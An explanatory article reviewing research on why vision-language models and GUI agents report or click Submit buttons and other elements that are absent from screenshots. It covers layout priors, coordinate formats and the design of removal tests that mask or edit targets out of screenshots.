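# Why vision-language models report buttons that are not on the screen, and how to test for it

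## What does it mean for a model to report a button that is not there?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a screenshot, it can describe the page, answer questions about it or output the screen coordinates of a button. A GUI agent is a model that operates a graphical user interface by choosing clicks, typing and other actions, which software carries out. Both sometimes report buttons, icons or menu entries that are not on the screen. Researchers classify this as hallucination, the usual term for model output that is false or unsupported by the input.

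Suppose a checkout page has fields for the card number and security code but no Submit button. A user uploads a screenshot and asks where the Submit button is, and the model answers that it is at the bottom right. If the model controls a browser, it clicks on the blank space there. Many checkout forms have a button in that spot, so the answer sounds plausible to anyone who has not looked at the screen.

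In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) report that models that locate elements on screenshots often output coordinates even when the target is absent. They attribute this to layout priors, which are learned expectations about which elements a page has and where they sit, such as a close button near the top right corner. The desktop benchmark OSWorld-G includes 54 items whose target is missing, and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters, correctly rejected three of them. This result shows that the fault is real but does not settle its cause, because a click on a missing target looks the same whether a layout prior produced it or the prompt left the model no other way to answer.

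### From screenshot to coordinates

A language model processes its input in tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. For an image, a component called the vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The encoder divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, making a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens for the whole image. If a 1920 × 1080 desktop goes in as one such image, each visual token represents an area about 120 pixels wide and 68 high, and a small button fills only part of it.

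Other designs keep more detail. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that accepts images at their native resolution and a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, so a larger screenshot yields more tokens.

The visual tokens then enter the prompt beside the tokens of the user's question, and the language model processes them together. It generates the answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. It does not check a list of the elements on the page at any step. The model produces the words "bottom right" when they are a likely continuation, and that likelihood depends on both the visual tokens and patterns in the training data.

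Models produce coordinates the same way. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that write a position as a string such as "[0.71, 0.23]", where the screen runs from 0 to 1 in each direction. The first decimal digits, 7 and 2, largely decide where the click lands. Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1000. In *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of media editing tasks, Qwen3-VL writes its click as JSON, and the surrounding software multiplies the horizontal value by the screen width and divides by 999. It applies the same rule to the vertical value using the screen height, so an output of (870, 910) becomes the pixel (1672, 983) on a 1920 × 1080 screen. *GroundAnything* (2026) replaces ordinary digits with 1,000 dedicated coordinate tokens, which are also entries in the model's vocabulary.

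If software assumes the wrong coordinate scale, it displaces every click. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on Android screenshots, uses a frame of 705 × 1567 for Claude, the true pixel size for the agent models GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, and a frame of 1000 × 1000 for the rest. A click on blank space may therefore come from a conversion error rather than a model error, which is worth checking first.

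### Grounding and the forms of the error

Grounding means turning a description such as "the Submit button" into a point or box on the screenshot. *SafeGround* (2026) represents it as a function *f* that takes a screenshot *x* and an instruction *q* and returns a point *ŷ*. The point is correct if it lies inside *B\**, the region the target occupies, and wrong otherwise.

This works as long as there is a target. On the checkout page, *B\** is empty, so every point is wrong, and the function has no value for "there is no such button". To be right, the model has to produce another kind of output, such as a sentence. Some prompts rule that out. The grounding prompt in GUIGuard-Bench requires a pair of numbers with no commentary, and the point must lie inside the target. Current models also return the point without a confidence estimate, as SafeGround notes, so the user can't tell a guess from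 a clear sighting.

The error takes three forms, which differ in how much the request gives away:

- **A yes/no answer.** The user asks whether the page has a Submit button, and the model answers yes.
- **A description.** The user asks what is on the page, and the model lists a Submit button that nobody had mentioned.
- **A click.** The user tells an agent to click Submit, and the agent outputs a point.

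An unprompted description is the most informative, because the wording of the request cannot have suggested the button. Clicks are harder to interpret, because the agent may have stated nothing in words, and the evaluator infers from the click a claim that a Submit button exists at that point.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

A fabricated element is one that the model reports or locates although nothing on the screen matches it. In a confusion error, the model chooses a real element that resembles the requested one but is wrong. Both names come from *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, by Zhang, Jing and colleagues. Two other failures can look much the same in the model's output.

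| Error | What the screen shows | What the agent does when told to click Submit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated element | No Submit button and nothing like one | Clicks blank page at the bottom right |
| Confusion error | A "Submit a review" link | Clicks the link |
| Wrong coordinates | A Submit button | Clicks beside it |
| Hidden element | The upper half of a page whose Submit button lies further down | Clicks something in view instead of scrolling |

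*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) has a clear example of wrong coordinates. An agent had to click "Notifications" on a settings page. Its written reasoning correctly placed the entry in the left sidebar, between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", but its coordinates pointed somewhere else. Smaller offsets have a plausible mechanical cause. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) attributes them to the mismatch between the model's output, which is in single pixels, and its vision encoder, which works in patches.

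Near misses are common. Tao and colleagues measured how far the clicks of ShowUI-2B, a small GUI agent, fell from the target on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of ordinary screenshots. The agent hit the target 75.9% of the time, and 84.5% of its clicks fell within a relative distance of 0.05, so more than a third of its misses were close.

To classify errors more finely, Tao and colleagues scattered icons at random over a Windows wallpaper and recorded the position of each. Their rule first checks whether the click lies inside the target, then whether it lies within a set distance of the target, then whether it lies within that distance of another icon. They call any other click a "confusion hallucination", the opposite of how Zhang and colleagues use the word. Such clicks made up only a small fraction of the errors. This is weak evidence about fabricated elements on real pages, because the target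 was always present and the random placement meant that models couldn't rely on where icons usually appear.

The rule also has a gap when the target is missing, because click coordinates alone are not enough to distinguish a confusion error from a fabricated element. Say the checkout page has a Cancel button at the bottom right but no Submit button, and the agent, told to click Submit, clicks Cancel. It may have mistaken Cancel for Submit, or it may have clicked where Submit usually sits and hit Cancel by accident. To find out, one would have to ask the model what it clicked, or move Cancel and see whether the click follows.

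A model may also report a button that exists on the page but is hidden from view. If a form's Submit button is below the visible part of the page, the model is right that the form has one but wrong to place it at the bottom right of the screenshot, and the agent should scroll. For *IGG*, Kim, Son and Oh (2026) built 601 tasks in 16 simulated applications, with targets that were off-screen, inside collapsed panels, behind popups or not yet active. On the tasks that needed scrolling, GPT-5.5 clicked the right element 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

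Qwen3-VL had more trouble revealing elements than recognizing them. When the researchers performed the revealing step for it, its accuracy over all tasks rose from 30.8% to 81.9%. In 207 of its 247 failed runs on tasks that required scrolling, it never scrolled. According to *Chart the Invisible* (2026), this can lead to a wrong click because an agent that only picks the most relevant element in view will pick something even when the right element is out of view. A benchmark that groups such runs with fabricated elements would count them as perception errors, although they are often failures to explore.

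### The missing Submit button as a formal example

All of these labels depend on a decision about what counts as the truth about the page. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask evaluators to state that decision. One of their worked examples is an invented case of a missing Submit button, involving a text-only web agent that reads the page's code instead of a screenshot.

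The agent has to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form's code contains two text fields and two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent outputs a click on a button with the identifier "submit-btn", which no element has, and explains that it will now click Submit to complete the payment.

To judge this output, Liu and colleagues specify three things:

- **The reference world *W*** is whatever defines the truth. Here it consists of the DOM (the browser's structured representation of the page), the instruction with the history so far, and a rule that the interactive elements are exactly those in the DOM.
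- **The view *V*** is the part of that world which the agent receives. Here it is the DOM as text.
- **The conflict policy *P*** determines which source wins when two disagree. Here the DOM wins, and an instruction cannot override it.

The evaluator then splits the output *y* into the separate claims *C(y)* that it makes or implies. A truth function *T* labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown for the input *x*. The output is a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false:

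∃ *c* ∈ *C(y)* such that *T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false

Liu and colleagues extract the claims that a button with the identifier "submit-btn" exists and that a Submit button is available, and they label both false.

The first verdict is beyond dispute, but the second depends on what the user wanted. In HTML, an ordinary button inside a form submits the form unless its code gives it another type. Neither button in the example has a type, so "Confirm Payment" works as a submit button despite its label. If the user wanted the button that sends the payment, an agent that clicked "Confirm Payment" did its job, and calling that a confusion error would be pedantic. If the user wanted a button labelled "Submit", the agent should say there is none and preferably mention "Confirm Payment". Test designers have to decide in advance whether the target is a label or a function, because this case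 can't be scored otherwise.

The conflict policy is also necessary, because an instruction to click the Submit button presupposes that one exists. If the policy always favored the instruction over the screen, the claim that the button exists would count as true, and no element named in an instruction could count as fabricated. No one would adopt that policy for a real page, yet a prompt that accepts only coordinates requires the model to act as if it applied.

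### Hidden code and greyed-out buttons

A VLM sees a screenshot, so the reference world has to be what is visible on the screen. Developers often keep a Submit button in the page code but hide it until the user has filled in every field. The button exists by the rule in Liu and colleagues' example, even though it isn't on the screen. A model that reports the button from the screenshot has fabricated it, because nothing in the picture supports the report.

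*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to judge it this way. It measures a GUI agent against the best decision available from what the agent could observe, and it treats the DOM as privileged information. This is meant to avoid blaming agents for what they could not see, but it also means that a lucky guess earns no credit. The screen can also show buttons that the DOM does not list, because some web applications paint their controls onto a canvas. A model that reports those buttons is correct. The DOM is therefore an unreliable answer key for tests on screenshots.

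A greyed-out Submit button is an easier case because it is on the screen, so a model that reports it has not invented anything. A model that says the button is ready to click is wrong about one of its properties, an error that Jin and colleagues classify under element attributes rather than element existence. The mistake is understandable, since *MMBench-GUI* (2025) lists telling inactive regions from active ones among the persistent difficulties of grounding. The sensible next step for an agent is to check what the form still needs, or to wait.

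The opposite error is missing a button that is there. Liu and colleagues imagine an agent whose internal picture of a page omits a real Submit button. If the agent admits that it is unsure how to proceed, it has said nothing false, but it still fails the task. A model that always said a button was absent would also never fabricate one, so a test needs pages with the button as well as pages without it.

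Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for false beliefs about the world. They exclude planning errors, where the agent understands the situation correctly but chooses badly, and incentive errors, where training or the prompt rewards a confident answer regardless of what the model has registered. But their formal definition covers only the claims in the output. One model may click a blank part of the page because its prompt requires coordinates, and another because its internal state represents a button there. Both models therefore fail the definition in the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the page or the prompt and compare the answers.

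## How does a model come to expect a button in a particular place?

A layout prior contains two expectations, one about whether a button is present and one about where it is. A page that asks for a card number probably has a Submit button, and if it does, the button probably sits below the last field, often on the right. A model can have either expectation without the other. It may assign a probability near 1 to a login form having a button, but treat every position on the page as equally likely. Or it may predict where Submit buttons usually go, but assign a probability near 0 to an order confirmation page having one.

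For a page of type *t*, the probability of a Submit button at location *ℓ* is the product of the two:

P(button at *ℓ* | *t*) = P(present | *t*) × P(*ℓ* | present, *t*)

The answer to a yes/no question about the button depends on the presence term. If the prompt accepts only coordinates, the model's click depends mostly on the position term. A model could estimate a 10% chance that there is a button and still click the bottom right corner, because it has to give a point and that one is its best guess.

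### Learning from screenshots and targets

A training example for grounding consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the position of the target. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SCREENHAYSTACK*, trained a model on Click-100k, a dataset of about 101,000 such examples. During training, the model predicts the tokens of the correct coordinates, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poor the prediction was. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, write the loss as

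L(*θ*; *x*, *y*) = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>)

Here *x* is the input (the screenshot and the instruction), *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the *t*th token of the correct answer, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> are the tokens before it, and *θ* are the model's weights. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability.

If the model can find the Submit button in the image, it can put nearly all its probability on the right digits. When it can't, for example because the button is only a few pixels wide after the image is shrunk, it minimizes its average loss by giving each position a probability equal to that position's share of the Submit buttons in the training examples. If 70% of those buttons had a horizontal coordinate starting with 8, the model does best by giving 8 a 70% probability as the first digit. The training objective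 therefore favors a position prior whenever the model can't determine the position from the image.

Grounding data alone is a poor source for the expectation that a particular button will be present. Every instruction in a dataset like Click-100k has a target, so a model trained on it can learn that whatever the user names is somewhere on the screen, whether the screen shows a checkout form or a weather map. To learn that checkout forms have Submit buttons, a model needs material in which the button is sometimes there and sometimes not, such as descriptions of whole pages. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, had some material of this kind. *GUI-Perturbed* lists image captions, parsed documents and records of agents using software among the model's training data.

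Published statistics on training data cover only the positions of targets. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) plots the center of every target box in several training datasets. Three collections of rendered web pages share one pattern, some other datasets are closer to uniform, and human-labeled data shows a different pattern for each program. A model's expectations about position therefore depend on which collection it learned from. The Phi-Ground team resampled its own web data to make the positions more even, and its results suggest that this helps on high-resolution screens.

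The skew also appears in test sets. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 994 questions about spatial relations on screenshots. With screen width and height each scaled to 1, the average target center is at (0.29, 0.24). Jahin and Parvez call this a slight top-left bias and attribute it to toolbars and sidebars in real interfaces. But a program drew the screens for 704 of the 994 questions, so its layout rules may be partly responsible.

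These figures pool search boxes, menu entries, close buttons and every other clickable element, so they don't give the position of Submit buttons on checkout pages. They show that training data is uneven enough for a model to pick up positional habits, but showing that it could teach a layout prior for one kind of button would require counts for that button.

### When seeing nothing is weak evidence

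Bayes' rule gives the strength that such an expectation should have once the model has looked at the page. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 95% of checkout forms have a Submit button. The model misses a button that is present 10% of the time, and it sees nothing in 98% of the cases where the button is absent. If it sees nothing, the probability that the button is there anyway is

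P(present | nothing seen) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.66

Counts for 1,000 forms make the result less surprising:

| | Forms | Nothing seen, 10% miss rate | Nothing seen, 2% miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button present | 950 | 95 | 19 |
| Button absent | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| Share of these cases with a button | | 66% | 28% |

So few forms lack a button that a mediocre detector will miss more buttons than there are forms without one. The two numbers are equal at a miss rate of about 5%. At a miss rate of 2%, there are fewer misses than forms without a button.

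Ordinary training might not correct the habit because, with the same numbers, a model can score higher by ignoring the image. A model that always answers yes is right 95% of the time. A model that reports what it sees but has a 10% miss rate is right on 855 forms with a button and 49 without, or 90.4% of the total. If the miss rate falls to 2%, reporting what it sees reaches 98% and becomes the better policy. The model that always answers yes is wrong on all 50 forms that lack a button, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 95%.

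A model can reasonably rely on its prior about where buttons appear when the page is ordinary and the image leaves real doubt because the button would be tiny, blurred or behind a popup. The prior is also useful for deciding where to look next. An agent that expects a Submit button at the bottom right should zoom in there or scroll down before it gives up.

Relying on the prior becomes an error when the page no longer comes from the population that produced the 95%. If half the forms lack the button, as they might in a test, the same 10% miss rate leaves only a 9% chance that the button is there when the model doesn't see it. Relying on the prior is also an error when the space is plainly blank. A wide Submit button is hard to overlook, so its miss rate is close to zero and the visual evidence should outweigh the prior. The model is also wrong to present an expectation as an observation,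 because a page may have no Submit button at the bottom right even if forms like it usually do.

The calculation in this example shows how much weight an expectation should get. A VLM does not carry it out explicitly and may give the expectation too much or too little weight.

### What models output when the image tells them little

If a model has a position prior, it should show when the image stops being informative. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL. A VLM attaches a positional encoding to each image patch to record where the patch came from. The researchers shuffled these encodings, so the model still received every patch but with the wrong location attached.

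Random guesses would have spread over the whole screen, with two answers about 0.52 of the screen diagonal apart on average. The average distance was 0.40 to 0.44 with normal encodings. With shuffled encodings it fell to about 0.16, so the answers bunched around a few preferred points. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on an internal spatial prior when the positional signal is weak.

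That prior may not be about page layouts. In one example from Tao and colleagues, the correct answer was (659, 857), but the model answered (1024, 512) with normal encodings and (1024, 356) with shuffled ones. Both 1024 and 512 are common image sizes, so the model may favor familiar numbers. They list frequently repeated digits among the possible sources of the bias. Their distance formula also compares runs on the same screenshot with the same instruction, so the clusters could reflect either one default point for every request or a layout prior, with different points for "Save" and "Close".

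Removing the image gives clearer evidence that the wording of a request carries information about position. Jahin and Parvez gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B their instructions with a blank canvas in place of the screenshot. Its clicks still landed in the right box 6.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% when it could see the screen. Random clicking would probably have done worse, because the median target covers 1.3% of the image on generated screens and 0.05% on real ones, although a few large targets could narrow the difference. The hits are stronger evidence than the fact that the model clicked at all, because the prompt asked only for a coordinate.

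Jahin and Parvez also swapped in screenshots from other questions about the same spatial relation, and accuracy fell only to 14.8%, partly because the generated screens reuse positions. The 142 questions about containment, for instance, share only four distinct reference elements. Heavy blurring, which removes the fine detail needed to read labels, left accuracy at 16.7%. The researchers infer that the model relies more on the overall layout than on the text, but they note that blurring alone can't distinguish failures to read text from failures to locate elements.

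A weak signal does not always lead a model to invent a position. When choosing the size of their test icons, Li and colleagues found that a model that cannot recognize a very small icon may repeat the same coordinate wherever the icon is, or may say that no such icon is visible. They do not report how often each response occurred. The second response is also false, because the icon was on the screen, but it would be correct if the icon were missing.

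Some default points are unrelated to where designers put buttons. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model from Meta, gave a point near the (0, 0) corner on more than 40% of the items in GUI-Primitives. A repeated coordinate is evidence of a layout prior only if it matches the usual position of the requested element.

### Moving a target that is still there

Another approach is to keep the target on the screen but move it around. Li and colleagues inserted small icons, such as a red star or a clock, into ten real screenshots. They placed each icon in every cell of a 40 × 40 grid, for 48,000 trials per model. All five open models tested were markedly less accurate in some regions, which the researchers call blind zones. These regions differed between models. Qwen3-VL-32B was less accurate in a band near the middle of the screen, while the GUI agents GTA1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were less accurate toward the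 right.

A red star has no usual place on a screen, so these maps show how well a model handles each region, whatever is in it. They give little evidence of where the model expects a Submit button.

The effect also appears with real elements. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional desktop software, the researchers marked the worst fifth of the grid for each model. Accuracy was on average 11.3 percentage points lower on targets inside those regions than on targets outside them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 36.8% inside and 52.9% outside. But the two groups contained different targets, and the ones inside might have been harder.

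To rule that out, Li and colleagues moved the same targets. They shifted the whole screenshot, and whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge:

*x′* = (*x* + Δ*x*) mod *W*,  *y′* = (*y* + Δ*y*) mod *H*

On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, shifting the image 700 pixels to the right and wrapping it around moves a button from a horizontal position of 1,600 to 380, along with most of its neighbors. Shifting targets into blind zones lowered accuracy by an average of 17.6 points, and shifting them out raised it by 8.1 points. Shifts that didn't move a target into or out of a blind zone changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so the damage to the page from wrapping can't explain the result. This is good causal evidence that absolute position matters, even when the target and its surroundings look the same.

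The click errors are weaker evidence of a pull toward a button's usual place. If one part of the screen attracted the clicks, the errors should point in similar directions. The researchers computed a score that is 1 when all errors share a direction and 0 when they scatter. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0.128 inside blind zones and 0.247 outside. There was therefore little pull toward any single spot, although the "Save" and "Close" buttons could each have attracted clicks to a different one.

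*GUI-Perturbed* comes closer to the layout question because it alters real web pages. It took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and rendered each page in several versions, including one with the buttons reordered and the styling changed, and another at 70% zoom. The paper tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two GUI models derived from it, with and without written reasoning.

Shuffling and restyling lowered the models' overall accuracy only slightly. Of 4,680 predictions, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, and only one of 12 statistical tests showed a significant loss. If the models had mostly been clicking where a button usually sits, the new order should have lowered their accuracy more. Individual predictions were still unstable, since about 15% of them switched between right and wrong.

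The 70% zoom reduced accuracy more. It turned 485 correct predictions into errors and 241 errors into correct predictions, and nine of 12 tests were significant. The researchers conclude that the models encode absolute positions at a fixed scale. But zooming out also makes every target smaller and therefore harder to hit, so the loss can't be attributed to position alone.

The researchers' more direct observation is that some clicks on the zoomed page hit whatever was now in the target's original position. This would fit a layout prior, because the model saw only the zoomed version in that trial and would have had to learn the original position in training. However, the researchers don't report how many clicks did this, and on a crowded page some wrong clicks will land there by chance.

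The models' errors also show a bias toward one side of the screen. Jahin and Parvez paired questions about the same screenshot, such as which element is to the left of Save and which is to the right. Fifteen of 19 models did better on the "left of" questions, and the average gap across all 19 was 16.9 percentage points. Clicks hit one of the two candidate elements 2.7 times as often when the left one was correct as when the right one was.

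The instruction affected where the models clicked. When a click hit either candidate, it hit the correct one 97.2% of the time for "left of" and 71.7% for "right of". These percentages are based on few clicks, because about 83% of predictions on the left/right questions missed both candidates.

Jahin and Parvez suggest that the bias toward the left comes from layout frequency, since Western interfaces place many controls on the left. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the training data. *GUI-Perturbed* reports the opposite bias, with higher accuracy for "right" than for "left". Both studies include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a single preference for the left side of the screen is unlikely to explain both results. GUI-Primitives is better controlled because it uses a paired design, while the left and right questions in GUI-Perturbed concern different elements, which may differ in difficulty.

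Most of the time, a wrong click may have a more ordinary cause. *ConClick* (2026) compares how densely wrong clicks fall near the target and elsewhere, for ten models and five datasets. Let *a* be the share of the screen that the target's neighborhood covers and *e* the share of wrong clicks that land in it. The ratio of the two densities is

*R* = (*e* / *a*) / ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *a*))

In a made-up example, if a neighborhood covers 1% of the screen and receives 20% of the wrong clicks, *R* is about 25. The density of wrong clicks was higher near the target in every dataset, for neighborhoods from two to five times the target's width and height. This is consistent with a model finding roughly the right place but misjudging the exact point. It does not rule out a layout prior, because a model relying on one would also click near a Submit button that is in its usual place.

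None of these position effects proves that models report absent elements, because the target was always on the screen. A blind zone could even make such reports less likely. A model that rarely saw targets at the bottom right during training may overlook a real Submit button there, but it may also seldom output coordinates in that area when the button is missing. The only way to find out whether the model still outputs a point, and where, is to remove the button.

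### Leaving information out of the training data

Experiments that control the training data can at least show where positional habits might come from. Li and colleagues took two existing models and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on a small dataset. Every example showed the same icon on an interface background, but the researchers left out examples with the icon in chosen parts of the screen. They then tested the models on icons in all parts of the screen.

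| Examples missing from training | Phi-3.5-Vision | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain horizontal positions | 76.9% | 94.4% |
| Certain vertical positions | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| A region defined by both | 53.9% | 77.4% |
| The same region, after adding examples there | 82.2% | 94.1% |

The icon and the wording never changed, so uneven coverage of screen positions in training is enough to create a blind zone. Li and colleagues infer that a model can fill a gap in one direction from examples elsewhere, but struggles if it has had few training examples from a whole region.

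On real data the effect was small. After fine-tuning on Click-100k, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.45% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Adding 23,392 examples, made by randomly cropping and padding existing ones, raised the score to 60.38%. Adding the same number of examples with targets moved into the model's blind zones raised it to 61.47%. Either gaps in coverage are a minor cause of blind zones in real models, or 23,392 examples were too few to fill them. Li and colleagues also name image resizing, positional encoding and the decoding of coordinates as possible causes.

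Training examples can also require an answer that the image doesn't show. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI studied this using canaries, which are artificial training records with a known secret. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three other VLMs on 10,000 examples, most of them ordinary grounding tasks. The canaries were Windows screenshots with an instruction to type a reference code. The code was legible in the screenshot in one condition and masked in the other, but the instruction and the correct answer were the same in both.

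After training, the researchers hid the code in every screenshot and checked whether the model had memorized it. They ranked the correct code by probability among *N* = 20,000 candidates and computed its exposure from the rank *r*:

exposure = log<sub>2</sub> *N* − log<sub>2</sub> *r*

The maximum is 14.29, when the correct code ranks first. Random ranking gives a median of about 1.

With masked codes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached a median exposure of 14.29 after four appearances of each canary. With legible codes, the median was only 1.39 after 128 appearances, which corresponds to a rank of roughly 7,600. The model had learned to read the legible codes instead of memorizing them. When the researchers replaced the legible code with a new one, the model typed the new one 91.2% of the time. Exposure for codes written in binary, which the model could see but had to translate, was between the other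 two conditions for up to 16 appearances and then approached the maximum.

This suggests that a model learns to find a button by its appearance when the button is easy to see, and otherwise to infer its position from the surroundings. Many training screenshots may unintentionally resemble the masked condition, because shrinking a large screenshot can make a small button illegible while the training answer still gives its correct coordinates.

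The analogy is imperfect because each secret code belonged to a single canary, whereas the usual place of a Submit button recurs across thousands of pages. A model could learn that place even from buttons it can see. One test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same checkout pages, mask the Submit button for one of them, and compare where they click on a form that has no Submit button.

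## What happens when the expected element is removed?

In a removal test, an experimenter starts with a screenshot in which the model finds the Submit button, removes the button and repeats the request. The model's answer should change if it depends on seeing the button, but the coordinates should stay much the same if it depends on where Submit buttons usually are.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on phone screenshots in *Agent-ScanKit*. They suspected that GUI agents exploit positional priors, such as "confirm buttons usually appear at the bottom-right", and neglect what is on the screen. When the researchers hid the target, most of the agents' clicks still landed where it had been. A layout prior would produce this result, but so would several other things, including the method used to hide the target.

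### How the researchers hid the target

Their first method, masking, paints the target black. If *s*(*x*, *y*) is the color of the pixel at (*x*, *y*), *e\** is the target and Ω(*e\**) is the region it occupies, the altered screenshot *s′* is

*s′*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if (*x*, *y*) ∈ Ω(*e\**), and *s*(*x*, *y*) otherwise

The second method, editing, fills the same region with colors interpolated from the pixels around it, so a button on a white page should blend into the white. A third change, zooming, keeps the target but moves it and cuts away most of the page. The researchers divide the screen into quarters and enlarge the quarter that contains the target until it fills the screen.

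They measure the effect of a change *P* as the agent's accuracy before it minus its accuracy after it:

Δ<sub>*P*</sub> = E[Acc(*π*(*s*, *g*)) − Acc(*π*(*P*(*s*), *g*))]

Here *π* is the agent, *g* is its goal and E is the average over all the steps tested. The researchers kept only steps that the agent had originally got right, so accuracy before the change was 100% and Δ is the share of steps that the agent then got wrong.

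"Accuracy" is a misleading term once the target is gone, because the scoring still counts a click on the target's old position as correct. If the Submit button were erased from the bottom right of a checkout page, an agent that clicked the blank space there would be scored as correct. Cheng and colleagues treat a small Δ as a sign that the agent is retrieving a memorized position, and a large Δ as a sign that it is reasoning about the screen.

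They evaluated 18 open agents with 2 to 72 billion parameters and give detailed removal results for 11 of them, all with 7 or 8 billion. The screenshots came from AndroidControl, AITZ and GUI-Odyssey, three benchmarks of phone tasks. At each step the agent received the user's overall goal and an instruction for that step.

### Most clicks stayed where they were

The first three columns of numbers give Δ in percentage points. The last three give the share of clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the agent's original click.

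| Agent | Δ, masked | Δ, edited | Δ, zoomed | Same spot, masked | Same spot, edited | Same spot, zoomed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 44.8 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 45.3% | 39.1% | 0.7% |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 7.3 | 13.7 | 98.8 | 94.4% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4 | 7.7 | 96.2 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| OdysseyAgent-7B | 37.9 | 33.8 | 62.0 | 57.6% | 63.6% | 5.7% |
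| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 | 1.8 | 47.0 | 99.5% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| UI-TARS-SFT-7B | 34.0 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 69.7% | 60.9% | 1.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6 | 37.0 | 44.6 | 79.5% | 54.2% | 0.4% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 | 36.4 | 42.9 | 46.0% | 56.0% | 1.3% |
| UI-TARS-DPO-7B | 35.6 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 56.3% | 60.6% | 1.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 60.6% | 64.7% | 0.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 43.5 | 41.0 | 38.9 | 49.0% | 54.8% | 0.4% |

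Every agent still passed at least half of the steps after masking or editing. Scores fell by an average of 30 points with masking and 28 with editing. After editing, the agents chose to click in 86.5% to 99.6% of the steps. If the targets were really gone, the false report rate was close to those figures, minus any clicks aimed at something else. Larger models did not consistently do better.

A large Δ is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. AgentCPM-GUI lost 49.8 points after masking. It switched to an action other than clicking in 19.0% of the steps, leaving 30.8% in which it clicked somewhere else. Some of those clicks may have been confusion errors on a neighboring button, and others may have been sensible attempts to reach the goal another way.

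Testing only the steps that an agent got right also biases the results toward the memory hypothesis. An agent that always clicks one of a few fixed spots gets a step right only when the target happens to be there. Hiding the target doesn't affect where it clicks, so its Δ is close to zero even if it has learned nothing about layouts.

### What was still visible

The formula for masking covers the whole element, but the researchers used a fixed block of 50 pixels, which hides a small icon but not a large button. A Submit button on a phone might be 900 pixels wide and 130 high. If the block is 50 pixels square, it covers about 2% of that button and perhaps one letter of its label. An agent that then clicks the button has found it on the screen, but the test wrongly records the click as a memorized position.

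The scoring is also generous. It puts both screen dimensions on a scale from 0 to 1000 and accepts any click within 14% of the target. On a screen of 1080 × 2400 pixels, that allows an error of 151 pixels sideways or 336 pixels up or down, enough to hit a different button. A circle of that size covers about 6% of the screen, so a random click would pass roughly one time in sixteen. But the tolerance can't explain most of the result, because after editing, ten of the eleven agents put more than half of their clicks within 50 pixels of the original point.

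A black patch might also work as a marker, since an agent told to tap something it can't find may tap the one thing on the screen that looks odd. If this were common, agents should have passed less often after editing, which leaves no black patch, but eight of the eleven passed more often. GUI-R1 is the clearest exception. Its loss rose from 15.6 points with the patch to 37.0 without it, which would fit with the patch having guided its clicks.

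The patch seems to have deterred other agents. UI-TARS-1.5 stopped clicking in 25.6% of the masked steps but only 4.3% of the edited ones, so it reacted much more to the patch than to the missing target. Because a patch can attract some agents and deter others, the average for masking is a poor measure of either effect.

Editing a button out of a screenshot can leave traces. Interpolation can leave a smooth smear on a textured background, and the button's border remains if the edit covers only the middle. An experimenter can avoid this by deleting the button from the page's code and rendering the page again. With a text-only web agent, the experimenter can instead delete the valid action from the agent's list of options.

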